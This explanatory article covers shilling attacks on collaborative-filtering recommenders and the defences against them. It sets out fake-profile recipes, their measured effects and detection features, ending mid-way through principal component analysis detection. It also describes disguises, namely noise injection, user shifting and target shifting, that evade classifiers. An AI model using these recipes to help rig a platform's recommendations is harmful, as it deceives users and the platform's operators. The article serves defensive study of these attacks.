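# Empirical defences against shilling attacks on collaborative filtering, and why they carry no formal guarantee

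## How fake profiles change what collaborative filtering recommends

Collaborative filtering predicts what a person will like from the ratings or choices of other people. Online shops and film services use it to choose which few of their many thousands of items to show each user. The method needs no description of the items. If the people who share your taste in ten films also liked an eleventh, the system recommends the eleventh to you.

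Collaborative filtering depends on users rating honestly, because anyone who can open accounts can enter ratings under false names, and the recommender learns from those ratings as it does from all the others. A shilling attack, also known as profile injection, adds fake user profiles to a recommender to change its recommendations. A fake profile is the set of ratings entered under one false identity, and the target item is the item the attacker wants to promote or demote. Shilling is a form of data poisoning, which *Manipulating Recommender Systems* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes as injecting crafted data into a model's training to manipulate its final recommendations.

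The usual motive for an attack is money. In *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*, Lam and Riedl (2004) noted that Sony Pictures admitted in 2001 to promoting films with quotes from critics who did not exist. They warned that unscrupulous producers might try something similar on recommenders. They also cited an experiment by Cosley and colleagues in which users moved their own ratings towards the prediction the system showed them, even when the experimenters had falsified it. If that holds generally, some users misled by an attack will then enter ratings that reinforce it.

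### From ratings to predictions

Collaborative filtering starts from a rating matrix, with a row for each user and a column for each item. The entry $r_{u,i}$ is the rating that user $u$ gave item $i$, often on a scale of one to five stars. Most entries are empty because users rate only a small part of the catalogue. The recommender estimates the missing ratings and shows each user a top-N list, which contains the N items with the highest estimates.

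Nearest-neighbour methods do this by looking for resemblances in the table. The user-based version finds people whose past ratings resemble those of user $u$ and averages their opinions of item $i$:

$$\hat r_{u,i} = \bar r_u + \frac{\sum_{v \in V} w_{u,v}\,(r_{v,i} - \bar r_v)}{\sum_{v \in V} |w_{u,v}|}$$

Here $V$ is the set of the $k$ users most similar to $u$ who have rated item $i$, with $k$ often set to 20, and $\bar r_u$ is the average of all the ratings that $u$ has given. The weight $w_{u,v}$ measures how similar $u$ and $v$ are. It is normally the Pearson correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that is high when two people's ratings rise and fall together. Subtracting each neighbour's average corrects for some people tending to give higher ratings than others.

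The item-based version compares columns instead of rows. To predict what $u$ will think of item $i$, it looks at the items $u$ has already rated and picks out the set $J$ of those most similar to $i$:

$$\hat r_{u,i} = \frac{\sum_{j \in J} s_{i,j}\, r_{u,j}}{\sum_{j \in J} |s_{i,j}|}$$

The similarity $s_{i,j}$ is high when users who rate item $i$ above their own average tend to do the same for item $j$. The formula averages the user's own ratings, and other people's ratings affect it only through the similarities, so an attacker has fewer ways to change the result.

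Matrix factorisation takes a different route. As Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009), in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, explain, it learns a short list of numbers (typically 20 to 100) for every user and another for every item, and predicts a rating by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results:

$$\hat r_{u,i} = q_i^{\top} p_u$$

One entry of the item's list $q_i$ might measure how far a film leans towards comedy, and the matching entry of the user's list $p_u$ how much that user enjoys comedy, though many of the learned entries have no such interpretation. Training chooses the lists that minimise the squared error over all known ratings, plus a penalty on large values that keeps the model from fitting noise. Fake ratings add their own terms to that sum, so training fits the lists to them too. Koren and colleagues describe a variant that gives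 each rating its own confidence weight, partly because a system may face users who try to tilt the ratings.

### One fake profile, worked through

*Identifying Attack Models for Secure Recommendation*, by Burke, Mobasher and colleagues, illustrates an attack with a small table of readers and books. This section uses a smaller, invented table to show the arithmetic. Alice has rated four films, and the system has to predict her rating for a fifth, the target.

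| | Film A | Film B | Film C | Film D | Target film | Correlation with Alice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 5 | 1 | 4 | 2 | ? | |
| Ben | 4 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Carla | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 5 | −0.89 |
| Fake profile | 5 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 0.90 |

Suppose the system uses only the nearest neighbour, and the table does not yet include the last row. Carla loved the target film, but her taste is the opposite of Alice's, so Alice's nearest neighbour is Ben. His five ratings average 2.6 and he gave the target 1, which is 1.6 below his average. Alice's average is 3, so the formula predicts 3 − 1.6 = 1.4 stars for her, and the system will not recommend the film.

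The attacker now adds the fake profile. Its ratings correlate with Alice's at 0.90, slightly higher than Ben's do, so it replaces Ben in the prediction. Its average rating is 3.4, and it gives the target 5, which is 1.6 higher. The prediction for Alice becomes 3 + 1.6 = 4.6 stars, even though no genuine user has changed a rating.

With two neighbours instead of one, Ben's rating would still count, and the prediction would be about 3.1. For the same reason, one fake account rarely achieves much against a real system with 20 neighbours, so attackers add dozens. The example also gives the attacker an unrealistic advantage, since the fake profile closely tracks ratings that Alice may never have made public. In practice, an attacker has to choose ratings that will correlate with those of people whose tastes they cannot see.

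### What goes into a fake profile

Every fake profile gives the target item the highest possible rating in a push attack, which aims to promote the item, or the lowest in a nuke attack, which aims to demote it. Each profile also rates other items, called filler items, so that it resembles a real user's. The classic attacks differ mainly in how they choose and rate the filler items, and so in what the attacker has to know.

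In the random attack, the attacker draws filler ratings at random around the average of all ratings in the system. Lam and Riedl used a bell curve with mean 3.6 and standard deviation 1.1, which matched their film data. The attacker needs only those two figures and can estimate them from a modest sample of ratings.

In the average attack, the attacker centres each filler rating on that item's average. Fake profiles then tend to give higher ratings to films that most people like and lower ratings to films they dislike, so the profiles correlate with far more people. The attacker must know the average rating of every filler item, but many sites show this figure beside the item, and film averages are public on the Internet Movie Database.

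The bandwagon attack requires less research, only a list of bestsellers. The attacker gives the highest rating to the target and a handful of bestsellers, then fills in the rest of each profile as in the random attack. Because many real users have rated the bestsellers, the fake profiles overlap with those of a large part of the user base.

In 2005 Mobasher, Burke and colleagues added the segment attack, which aims only at one audience, in *Effective Attack Models for Shilling Item-Based Collaborative Filtering Systems*. In their example, an author of children's fantasy would much rather reach Harry Potter fans than readers of gardening books. The attacker gives the highest rating to the target and to several items that the chosen audience likes. The attack works best when the attacker also gives the lowest rating to everything else. The attacker must know what the audience likes, which is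 ordinary marketing knowledge.

At the other extreme, the fake profiles in a perfect-knowledge attack match the real data exactly except for their bias for or against the target. Burke and colleagues considered this attack analytically clear but doubted that a real attacker could carry it out.

These recipes are two decades old and still serve as benchmarks. *Auditing Representation-Space Fraud Detection* (2026) uses the random, average and bandwagon attacks as its reference attacks. *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* (2026) adapts the idea to systems that record clicks or purchases instead of star ratings. In these systems, a fake user interacts with the target item and some other items. The random attack chooses the other items at random, while the popular attack uses one tenth popular items and nine tenths random ones.

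### Measuring the damage

The most direct measure is prediction shift, which is the target item's predicted rating for a user after an attack minus the prediction before it. For Alice, this was 4.6 − 1.4 = 3.2 stars. Researchers average the shift over users and a range of target items. An older measure, which Lam and Riedl trace to *Promoting Recommendations* (O'Mahony, Hurley and Silvestre, 2002), is the share of target predictions that an attack fails to push to the end of the scale. It works badly for algorithms that rarely predict extreme values.

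Users mostly see lists of recommendations and seldom look up a predicted rating. A gain of a fifth of a star may put a well-liked film on thousands of lists, but an unpopular film can gain a whole star and still appear on none. Hit ratio therefore measures the share of users whose top-N list contains the target item. Lam and Riedl used a similar measure, the expected number of target items in a user's top 40, with ties broken at random. They chose 40 after examining 137,991 searches on a film site, where half the users stopped looking within the first 40 titles.

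That site was MovieLens, a film recommender run by the GroupLens research group at the University of Minnesota, and its ratings have become the field's standard test data. The older attack studies most often use MovieLens 100K, which GroupLens collected in 1997 and 1998. It has 100,000 ratings of 1,682 films by 943 users, which fill about 6 per cent of the matrix. MovieLens 1M, as described in RecZoo's *Movielens1M_m1*, has 1,000,209 ratings of roughly 3,900 films by 6,040 users. A much newer GroupLens release runs to October 2023 and has 32 million ratings of 87,585 films by 200,948 users, which fill only about 0.18 per cent of its matrix.

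In *MovieLens Datasets*, an account of the site's history, GroupLens reports that the distribution of ratings stayed surprisingly constant over 17 years of redesigns and changing membership. An attacker who learned the overall average once could therefore have kept using it. GroupLens also left users with fewer than 20 ratings out of the data, so the casual visitors found on any real site are missing. This may make unusual profiles easier for a defence to spot here than elsewhere.

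### Lam and Riedl's experiment

Lam and Riedl, of GroupLens, used a larger extract from the site, with 999,799 ratings of 3,404 films by 7,463 users. They ran 24 experiments, one for each combination of two algorithms (user-based and item-based), two attacks (random and average), two aims (push and nuke) and three attack sizes (25, 50 and 100 fake users). The 22 target films had between 0 and 2,654 ratings each. The fake users, which they called bots, rated every film in the catalogue.

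The table below shows the results with 100 bots. A positive shift means that predictions moved in the direction the attacker wanted. The last column gives the rise in mean absolute error (MAE), the average gap between predicted and actual ratings.

| Algorithm | Attack | Prediction shift (stars) | Change in top-40 appearances | Rise in MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User-based | Random push | 0.83 | +1,649% | 0.009 |
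| User-based | Average push | 1.30 | +1,918% | 0.019 |
| User-based | Random nuke | 0.76 | −32% | 0.010 |
| User-based | Average nuke | 0.96 | −75% | 0.023 |
| Item-based | Random push | 0.07 | +229% | 0.004 |
| Item-based | Average push | 0.47 | +117% | 0.010 |
| Item-based | Random nuke | −0.09 | +333% | 0.004 |
| Item-based | Average nuke | 0.36 | −71% | 0.014 |

The user-based algorithm did very badly. Before the attack, a user's top 40 contained an average of 0.57 target films. After 100 average-attack bots were added, it contained about eleven, half of all the target films. Even 25 bots, a third of one per cent of the user base, raised predictions by a full star. A colleague suggested that 20 neighbours were too few and that the bots were crowding out the genuine ones, so Lam and Riedl repeated some runs with 500. The larger neighbourhood was slightly easier to attack.

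The item-based algorithm resisted the attacks much better, and Lam and Riedl advised operators to prefer it, though its results are the least consistent in the table. The random push barely changed the predictions but more than tripled the target films' appearances in top-40 lists, from a very low base. The random nuke backfired and made its targets more visible, for reasons they could not fully explain. Measuring prediction shift alone would have missed most of these effects.

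Lam and Riedl also looked at which films were easiest to push. Under the user-based algorithm, a film's popularity accounted for 87 per cent of the variation in how far an attack raised its appearances in top-40 lists, and films with few ratings gained most. New releases have few ratings by definition and are also the products sellers most want to promote. Lam and Riedl suggested giving new items initial ratings from a trusted source, such as professional critics. A long-standing MovieLens member was convinced that people were already shilling new films on the site, but Lam and Riedl searched hard for signs of it and found none.

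Lam and Riedl expected that an operator could not detect such an attack by watching the system's ordinary accuracy. They measured MAE before and after each attack by training on four fifths of the ratings and predicting the remaining fifth. The largest rise was 0.023 on a five-point scale, which no user would notice. But some of the rises were as large as the differences that researchers treat as significant when they compare algorithms, so an attentive operator might have spotted them. Lam and Riedl concluded that they had insufficient evidence to support or reject their hypothesis, and advised operators to watch such measures but to stay concerned about attacks regardless.

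An attack can badly distort predictions for its targets while barely changing overall MAE. The 22 target films together held about 10,000 of the million ratings, so adding a full star of error to every one of those and changing nothing else would raise MAE by only 0.01. An attack on a single obscure film would not visibly change the average. Lam and Riedl's bots were far cruder than they needed to be. A hundred accounts each rated 3,404 films, adding 340,400 ratings, so the bots made up about 1 per cent of the users but supplied a quarter of all the ratings. Lam and Riedl pointed out that an operator could have caught them by looking for accounts with abnormally many ratings, and that a real attacker would be subtler.

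Within about a year of the advice to prefer item-based algorithms, Burke and colleagues showed in a toy example how to attack them. These algorithms resist the random and average attacks because they compare columns of the matrix, and an attacker writes whole rows but can add only a few entries to each column. Burke and colleagues added five fake profiles to a table of eight genuine users. Each profile gave the target the same top rating as the items that a user called Alice liked, while the ratings of the items she did not like varied. The similarity between the target and Alice's favourite item, on a scale from −1 to 1, rose from −0.78 to 0.77.

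The segment attack makes this trick practical because it requires knowing a group's tastes rather than one person's. Mobasher and colleagues tested it on MovieLens 100K with 50 target films. They aimed it at horror fans, defined as users who had given four or five stars to at least three of *Alien*, *Psycho*, *The Shining*, *Jaws* and *The Birds*. Among these users, the segment attack beat the average attack on both prediction shift and hit ratio, although it requires less knowledge. The hit ratio was already high at an attack size of 1 per cent, which on this dataset means nine or ten accounts. The effect was much smaller for users outside the segment, which suits the attacker because people who dislike horror are the most likely to complain about being shown it. *Toward trustworthy recommender systems* (2007) later reported from more extensive simulations that user-based and item-based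 algorithms are both highly vulnerable to particular attacks, and that hybrids, which combine several kinds of recommender, may be less vulnerable.

### Defences, and two kinds of assurance

Researchers have developed three families of defence against these attacks. Profile filtering tries to identify and remove fake profiles before the recommender trains on the data. Robust aggregation keeps every profile but gives less weight to extreme or ill-fitting ratings. The third family trains the model on simulated attacks. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Recommender Systems* (2022) describes this as alternating between generating attacks and training the model.

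Prediction shift and hit ratio can measure how well all three work, by comparing an attack's damage with and without the defence. Filters also need their own measures. Recall is the share of fake profiles that a detector catches, and precision is the share of flagged profiles that are fake. Precision can be low even when recall is high, because fake profiles are usually rare. On a site with 10,000 real users and 100 fake ones, a detector that flags 90 per cent of the fakes and 5 per cent of the real users has a recall of 90 per cent. But it flags 90 fake profiles and 500 real ones, so its precision is about 15 per cent, and an operator who deletes every flagged profile will delete mostly real ones.

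Both figures also depend on the suspicion score above which the detector flags a profile. Many studies therefore report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which does not require choosing a threshold. AUROC is the probability that the detector scores a random fake profile as more suspicious than a random real one, so 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means chance performance. It does not depend on how rare fake profiles are, so a detector with an excellent AUROC can still have poor precision on a real site.

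All of these numbers come from trying particular attacks. A defence has empirical robustness if it performs well against the attacks that someone tried. The item-based algorithm had this robustness in 2004, when it had been tested against two attacks, but a third attack later succeeded.

A certificate is a proved bound on the worst-case harm from any attack within a stated limit, such as at most $e$ fake users. It holds whatever ratings the fake users enter, including patterns nobody has thought of yet, but it no longer applies once an attacker controls $e + 1$ accounts. *Robust Recommender System* (2023), a survey, lists certifiable training as a separate category alongside fraudster detection and adversarial training.

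## Filters built on rating statistics

Profile filtering works only if fake profiles look different from real ones. They can be expected to, because an attacker wants the largest effect from the fewest accounts, does not know what each real user thinks, and usually generates the ratings with a script.

Chirita, Nejdl and Zamfir built a detector on this idea in *Preventing Shilling Attacks in Online Recommender Systems* (2005). It uses summary statistics of each profile to estimate the probability $P_v$ that profile $v$ is fake. The recommender then replaces the similarity $w_{u,v}$ in its prediction formula with $w_{u,v}(1 - P_v)$, so a profile with $P_v = 1$ has no influence.

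Burke, Mobasher, Williams and Bhaumik, of DePaul University, instead trained a classifier on labelled examples of real and fake profiles. In *Classification features for attack detection in collaborative recommender systems* (2006), they reported that it did better than the earlier, more general detectors once its inputs included features derived from known attacks. Williams describes the features and tests in detail in a technical report of June 2006, *Profile Injection Attack Detection for Securing Collaborative Recommender Systems*.

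### What each feature measures

The best-known feature is Chirita and colleagues' rating deviation from mean agreement (RDMA):

$$\text{RDMA}_u = \frac{1}{N_u}\sum_{i}\frac{|r_{u,i}-\bar r_i|}{n_i}$$

The sum runs over the $N_u$ items that user $u$ has rated. For each item, $\bar r_i$ is its average rating and $n_i$ is its number of ratings. Disagreeing with the average therefore counts much more on an obscure item than on a popular one. A fake profile tends to score high because it has to give the target an extreme rating, and the items most worth pushing have few ratings. Filler items drawn at random also raise the score, since many are obscure films that real users seldom rate.

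The invented table below compares a real user with a fake profile from an average attack. The counts and averages include both profiles.

| Film | Ratings received | Average | Real user's rating | Term in the sum | Fake profile's rating | Term in the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film A | 400 | 4.0 | 5 | 1.0/400 = 0.0025 | 4 | 0 |
| Film B | 200 | 3.5 | 3 | 0.5/200 = 0.0025 | 4 | 0.5/200 = 0.0025 |
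| Film C | 100 | 3.0 | 4 | 1.0/100 = 0.0100 | 3 | 0 |
| Target film | 10 | 2.5 | 3 | 0.5/10 = 0.0500 | 5 | 2.5/10 = 0.2500 |
| RDMA | | | | 0.0650/4 = 0.016 | | 0.2525/4 = 0.063 |

The fake profile scores almost four times as high as the real user, and 99 per cent of its score comes from the target film. But if the real user had loved that film and given it 5, their RDMA would have been 0.066, slightly above the fake's, so RDMA cannot distinguish shills from real users with unusual taste.

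RDMA also becomes less effective as the attack grows. Suppose the attacker adds 40 more profiles like this one. The target now has 50 ratings with an average of 4.5, so a rating of 5 is close to normal. If the other films' figures stay the same, the fake profile's RDMA falls to 0.003, while the real user's is 0.011, which makes the real user look more suspicious.

The DePaul group added two variants. Weighted deviation from mean agreement (WDMA) squares the number of ratings, which concentrates the score even more on rarely rated items:

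$$\text{WDMA}_u = \frac{1}{N_u}\sum_{i}\frac{|r_{u,i}-\bar r_i|}{n_i^2}$$

In the example, this widens the gap between the fake and real profiles from 3.9 times to 4.9 times. Weighted degree of agreement (WDA) is the RDMA sum without the division by $N_u$. Dropping the division prevents an attacker from lowering the score by rating many popular films close to their averages. In RDMA, each such rating adds almost nothing to the sum but increases $N_u$.

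Chirita and colleagues' other main feature, the degree of similarity with top neighbours (DegSim), looks at a profile's relations with other profiles:

$$\text{DegSim}_u = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{v \in V_k(u)} w_{u,v}$$

$V_k(u)$ is the set of the $k$ profiles most similar to $u$, and $w_{u,v}$ is the Pearson correlation as before. Fake profiles from the same script often resemble one another, and an average attack also produces profiles that correlate with many real users. Either effect can raise DegSim. Long profiles from a random attack can lower it, because random ratings correlate poorly with almost everyone's. Williams therefore used one version that averaged over 450 neighbours, about half the users in the data, and another that used only the two nearest and discounted similarities based on few shared films.

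Length variance catches profiles with an abnormal number of ratings:

$$\text{LengthVar}_u = \frac{|N_u-\bar N|}{\sum_v (N_v-\bar N)^2}$$

$\bar N$ is the average profile length. The denominator is the same for everyone, so only the distance from the average affects the ranking. In MovieLens 100K the average user has rated 106 films. A bot that rates the whole catalogue of 1,682 films is 1,576 above the average, much further from it than any ordinary viewer.

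### Features written for particular attacks

These general features could not reliably distinguish fake profiles from genuine but unusual ones, especially when the profiles were short. The DePaul group therefore designed more features based on the rules that known attacks use to generate profiles.

Filler mean variance looks for the average attack. The detector takes each top-rated item in a profile in turn, supposes that it is the target, and measures how far the remaining ratings stray from their items' averages:

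$$\text{MeanVar}(t,u) = \frac{1}{N_u-1}\sum_{i \neq t}(r_{u,i}-\bar r_i)^2$$

The filter keeps the supposed target $t$ that gives the smallest value. A very small value means the user agrees with the crowd about every film except one. An average attack produces this pattern, but real people rarely do.

For the segment attack, the detector separates the items to which the user gave their highest rating from the rest of the profile. The difference between the two groups' average ratings is the filler mean target difference (FMTD). A segment attack that uses only 5s and 1s scores 4, the largest difference possible on a five-point scale. Another feature, target model focus, measures how often the detector picks out the same suspected targets in other profiles, because fifty profiles that single out the same film are stronger evidence of an attack than one odd profile.

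Williams measured each feature's information gain, which is how much learning the feature's value reduces uncertainty, in bits, about whether a profile is fake. The figures below are for push attacks that added 5 per cent to the user base, averaged over eight filler sizes from 3 to 100 per cent of the catalogue.

| Feature | Random | Average | Bandwagon | Segment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length variance | 0.267 | 0.267 | 0.267 | 0.269 |
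| WDMA | 0.248 | 0.238 | 0.248 | 0.229 |
| RDMA | 0.240 | 0.229 | 0.240 | 0.239 |
| DegSim, 450 neighbours | 0.161 | 0.116 | 0.180 | 0.180 |
| FMTD | 0.130 | 0.189 | 0.131 | 0.276 |

With 47 fake profiles among 990, the initial uncertainty about whether a profile is fake is only 0.276 bits, so no feature can have a higher information gain than that. FMTD reaches this maximum on the segment attack, which means that it alone separated the fakes from the real users essentially perfectly. It is much less useful against the random attack, which builds its profiles in a way that FMTD does not capture.

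Length variance scores close to the maximum everywhere. Its average is so high that it must have scored well at every filler size, even 3 per cent. A fake profile of that size has about 50 ratings, and so do the profiles of plenty of real users. The filter probably still works there because all the fake profiles in each simulated attack have exactly the same length, a giveaway that an attacker could remove by varying the length a little.

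### What the classifier caught, and whom it removed

To train a classifier, Williams made labelled examples from MovieLens 100K by treating every existing user as real and adding simulated attacks. Williams used half of the ratings for training and half for testing, added 19 attacks of different types and filler sizes to the training half, and gave the classifier 15 features for each profile. For the segment attack, Williams trained on fans of Harrison Ford and tested on fans of horror films, so that the classifier could not rely on memorised titles.

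Williams first fixed the attack size at 1 per cent and varied the filler size. The classifier caught random and bandwagon attacks easily, even when profiles were short. Average and segment attacks were harder to catch at small filler sizes but became easy as the profiles grew. Williams then varied the attack size at 3 per cent filler, the hardest setting. Recall for the random, average and bandwagon attacks declined slowly as the attack grew. Recall for the segment attack rose with attack size, and was very poor at 0.5 per cent, or about five accounts.

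Williams reported specificity, the share of real users the classifier keeps, instead of precision, because every real user removed is a loss to the recommender. With no attack, specificity was just over 97 per cent, so the classifier discarded about 3 per cent of real users. Mean absolute error rose from 0.7742 to 0.7772, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Average accuracy hardly drops, but the people removed are likely to have unusual tastes, and recommendations for others like them depend on their ratings. Precision is also poor at this rate. Three per cent of 943 users is about 28 people, so even if the classifier caught all nine fakes in a 1 per cent attack, only about a quarter of the profiles it flagged would be fake.

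Williams, Bhaumik and colleagues reported much better figures from a narrower test in *Evaluation of Profile Injection Attacks In Collaborative Recommender Systems*. They trained a decision tree, a classifier that applies a series of yes-or-no tests, on two features, WDA and FMTD. Against a 1 per cent segment attack on horror fans, averaged over the same eight filler sizes, it detected all nine fake profiles and wrongly flagged an average of 0.7 of the 943 real users, for a recall of 100 per cent and a precision of 93 per cent. But the tree was trained only on segment attacks and tested on another segment attack, and one of its two features was designed to detect that type of attack.

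Operators ultimately care about how much damage a filter lets through. Without a filter, a 5 per cent random attack raised the target's predicted rating by about 1.4 stars, and an average attack of the same size raised it by about 1.7. Williams found that Chirita and colleagues' detector cut the effect of small average attacks by at least half but did less well against random ones. The trained classifier did better on both, except against the largest attacks, where the fake profiles had begun to change what counted as normal. The older detector still did better against segment attacks below 3 per cent.

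Chirita and colleagues had tested their detector under easier conditions. Their fake profiles rated every item in the catalogue and promoted three films at once, all with few ratings and low averages. RDMA penalises top ratings for such films most heavily.

### Three ways to disguise a profile

All these tests used attacks that followed the published recipes. An attacker who knows a filter is in place has a reason to depart from them. *Detection of obfuscated attacks in collaborative recommender systems* (Williams, Mobasher and colleagues, 2006) examined three simple ways to do so.

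Noise injection adds a separate random number to each filler rating. This weakens the suspiciously close match between an average attack's ratings and the films' averages. The tests Williams reported drew these numbers from a bell curve and multiplied them by 0.2, a small change on a five-point scale.

In user shifting, the attacker instead picks one random amount for each fake profile and raises or lowers all its filler ratings by that amount. Some fake users then look generous and others harsh, as real users do.

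Target shifting rates the target 4 stars instead of 5, or 2 instead of 1 in a nuke attack. This helps the attacker evade detection because the features treat only items with the most extreme rating as possible targets.

All three techniques leave the choice of films in the profile unchanged and require no further knowledge of the system. Williams applied them to average and random attacks of 1 per cent and ran the classifier again. Target shifting made little difference to detection. Noise and user shifting reduced detection much more, especially at small filler sizes, where recall for the average push attack fell by more than 37 per cent. Results for the random push attack were similar. In nuke attacks, recall fell by more than 30 per cent for the average attack and more than 50 per cent for the random one. Longer profiles remained easier to detect because they give the classifier more ratings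 to work with.

These changes weakened the attacks very little. On a system with no filter, and at the best filler size for each attack, the noisy and shifted versions moved predictions nearly as far as the originals. On a system with the filter, user shifting made both attacks more damaging. Noise also strengthened the average attack, but it slightly weakened the random attack, probably because that attack already consists of noise and its poor correlation with film averages helps the filter detect it. Target shifting did weaken the attacks somewhat, though Williams pointed out that 4 stars may work almost as well as 5 when the target starts from a low rating.

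### A reply that left the classifier alone

The obvious response would be to add disguised profiles to the training data. Williams left this for future work, suggesting that a genetic algorithm, which improves candidate solutions by repeated variation and selection, could search for attacks that evade the detector. Those attacks could then serve as new training examples. The immediate response was to change the recommender and monitor items as well as profiles.

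The change to the recommender was an existing technique for improving predictions. When two users have rated fewer than 50 films in common, the system multiplies their similarity by $n/50$, where $n is the number they share. This greatly reduces the influence of short fake profiles. A profile that rates a random 3 per cent of the catalogue will share only about three films with a user who has rated 106, so even a correlation of 0.9 shrinks to less than 0.06. With both this discount and the classifier, the largest prediction shift from any tested attack was 0.06 stars, compared with 0.86 against the basic algorithm.

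That is a large improvement, but it depends on the attacker choosing filler films at random. A profile full of popular films shares many more ratings with other users, and Williams conceded that the combination might not work as well against such profiles. Attackers later also used popular filler items against detectors based on principal component analysis.

To watch the items, Williams borrowed control charts from factory quality control. The operator groups films that have similar numbers of ratings and similar averages, then flags any film whose average falls outside the limits

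$$\bar X \pm \frac{3\bar S}{\sqrt{n-0.5}}$$

where $\bar X$ is the group's average rating, $\bar S$ is its average standard deviation, and $n$ is the average number of ratings per film. (The formula is an approximation for $n$ of at least 25.) In the group with few ratings and low averages, a typical film had 31 ratings averaging 2.61. If the standard deviation is 1, the upper limit is about 3.15. A 3 per cent attack adds 28 top ratings, which lift the average to about 3.7 and set off the alarm. A popular, well-liked film with 246 ratings averaging 3.82 would move only to 3.94, below its limit of about 4.01.

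The experiments followed the same pattern. At an attack size of 3 per cent, the charts detected every push attack on films with few ratings, and on films with a moderate number of ratings and a low average. The charts were weakest on popular films with high averages, but those are also the hardest to manipulate.

Williams also divided seven months of ratings into three-day intervals and looked for sudden jumps in a film's average. This method could identify when an attack occurred, but it raised many more false alarms than the control charts, and an attacker can counter it by spreading the ratings over a longer period.

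Both methods ignore filler ratings, so noise and user shifting don't help an attacker evade them. But they identify only a film or a period, and the operator must still work out which accounts are fake. Williams tested them separately from the classifier, on attacks that gave the target exactly the maximum or minimum rating, and described combining all three in one system as future work.

### The assumption that failed

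The DePaul group knew that attackers need not use a published attack, but argued that the classifier should work anyway. The known attacks came from studying the recommendation algorithms to find the inputs with the greatest effect, so an attack that departs from them should be weaker. A weaker attack needs more accounts to do the same damage, and a large influx of accounts is easy to notice by other means.

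The argument fails at its first step, because noise and user shifting let attacks depart from the recipes with almost no loss of effect. User shifting barely affects Pearson correlation, which subtracts each user's average before comparing ratings. A profile that rates three films 2, 3 and 4 therefore has the same correlation with Alice as one that rates them 3, 4 and 5. If the films' averages are 2, 3 and 4, however, filler mean variance is zero for the first profile, a strong sign of an average attack, and 1 for the second. The attacker can therefore change what the detector measures while keeping the correlations that give the profile its influence, apart from small losses where a shifted rating would fall outside the five-point scale.

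The classifier worked only if fake profiles kept the statistical marks of the attacks from which its designers had derived the features. Some of those marks made the attack easier to script but contributed little to its effect. More than a decade later, Kapoor, Gupta and Kumar (2018), in *An Obfuscated Attack Detection Approach for Collaborative Recommender Systems*, still considered existing detectors weaker against disguised attacks, and proposed a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. A better classifier can use the remaining marks more fully, but a profile copied from a real user may have none except its rating of the target. Researchers tried such profiles against these features in 2026.

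## Detecting groups of similar profiles with principal component analysis

The DePaul classifier judged each profile separately and needed labelled examples of attacks. Real attacks come in groups, with dozens of accounts from one script all promoting the same item. A detector that compares profiles with one another can use their similarity to find them without labelled examples. Mehta, Hofmann and Fankhauser (2007) proposed such a detector in *Lies and propaganda*, complaining that existing filters had low precision and needed a lot of training data.

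Their detector is unsupervised, meaning it works on unlabelled data. This matters because most recommender datasets do not label which profiles belong to an attack (*Towards Robust Recommendation*, 2024). In *Unsupervised Shilling Detection for Collaborative Filtering*, Mehta (2007) looked for simple detectors of this kind that an operator could plug into an existing system. Mehta and Nejdl gave a longer treatment in 2009. The method is usually called PCA VarSelect, where PCA stands for principal component analysis.

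### Covariance between users

The detector first standardises each profile by subtracting the user's average rating and dividing by the standard deviation of their ratings, so that a generous rater and a harsh one with the same preferences look alike. This largely cancels the user-shifting disguise.

The detector then computes the covariance between every pair of users:

$$z_{u,i} = \frac{r_{u,i}-\bar r_u}{\sigma_u}, \qquad S_{u,v} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i} z_{u,i}\,z_{v,i}$$

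Here $\sigma_u$ is the standard deviation of user $u$'s ratings and $M$ is the number of films in the catalogue. Unrated films count as zero, so only films that both users have rated affect the sum. The covariance is large when two users have rated many of the same films and tend to like the same ones.

Unlike the covariance used in principal component analysis, the Pearson correlation in a nearest-neighbour recommender is computed only over the films both users have rated. If two users have three films in common and agree perfectly about them, their correlation is 1, but their covariance is still close to zero because three films are a tiny part of the catalogue.

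### Principal components

Principal component analysis summarises a large table of covariances by a few main patterns. The first component is a list of weights, one for each user, called loadings. Their squares add up to 1, and PCA chooses them to make the following sum as large as possible:

$$\sum_{u}\sum_{v} x_u\,x_v\,S_{u,v}$$

PCA VarSelect treats each user as a variable and each film as an observation, whereas analysts normally treat people as the observations and their characteristics as the variables. Users whose ratings vary together with those of many others get large loadings on the first component. Each later component is computed the same way, but must be at right angles to the earlier ones.

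The loadings also satisfy an equation that shows where a small one comes from:

$$\lambda\, x_u = \sum_{v} S_{u,v}\,x_v$$

The number $\lambda$ measures how much of the total variation the component accounts for. A user's loading is a weighted sum of their covariances with all other users, with the most weight on users who have large loadings. A user who has little covariance with those users therefore gets a small loading.

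The invented table below has three real users and two fake profiles. The covariances are scaled so that each user's covariance with themselves is 1.

| | Dana | Emil | Farah | Fake 1 | Fake 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Emil | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Farah | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Fake 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Fake 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
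| Loading on first component | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

The real users have loadings of 0.56 and the fakes 0.17. The gap is wider after squaring, at 0.31 against 0.03.

PCA VarSelect repeats this on the whole user base with several components, usually three to five. It gives each user a score by adding up their squared loadings:

$$d_u = \sum_{k=1}^{K} x_{k,u}^2$$

It then sorts the users by $d_u$ and flags the $r$ users with the lowest scores. The operator has to choose $r$, because the calculation doesn't estimate how many profiles are fake.

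### Why an average attack produces small loadings

Fake profiles from an average attack correlate well with many real users, which is why the attack works. They still have small loadings, mostly because of which films they rate.

Suppose a catalogue has 1,600 films, of which 100 are hits. Each real user has rated 100 films, half of them hits and half spread over the other 1,500. Two real users will then share about 27 films, about 25 of them hits. A fake profile that rates 100 films drawn at random from the whole catalogue will include only about six hits and share about six films in total with a real user. However well the two agree about the films they share, their covariance will be much smaller than that between two typical real users.

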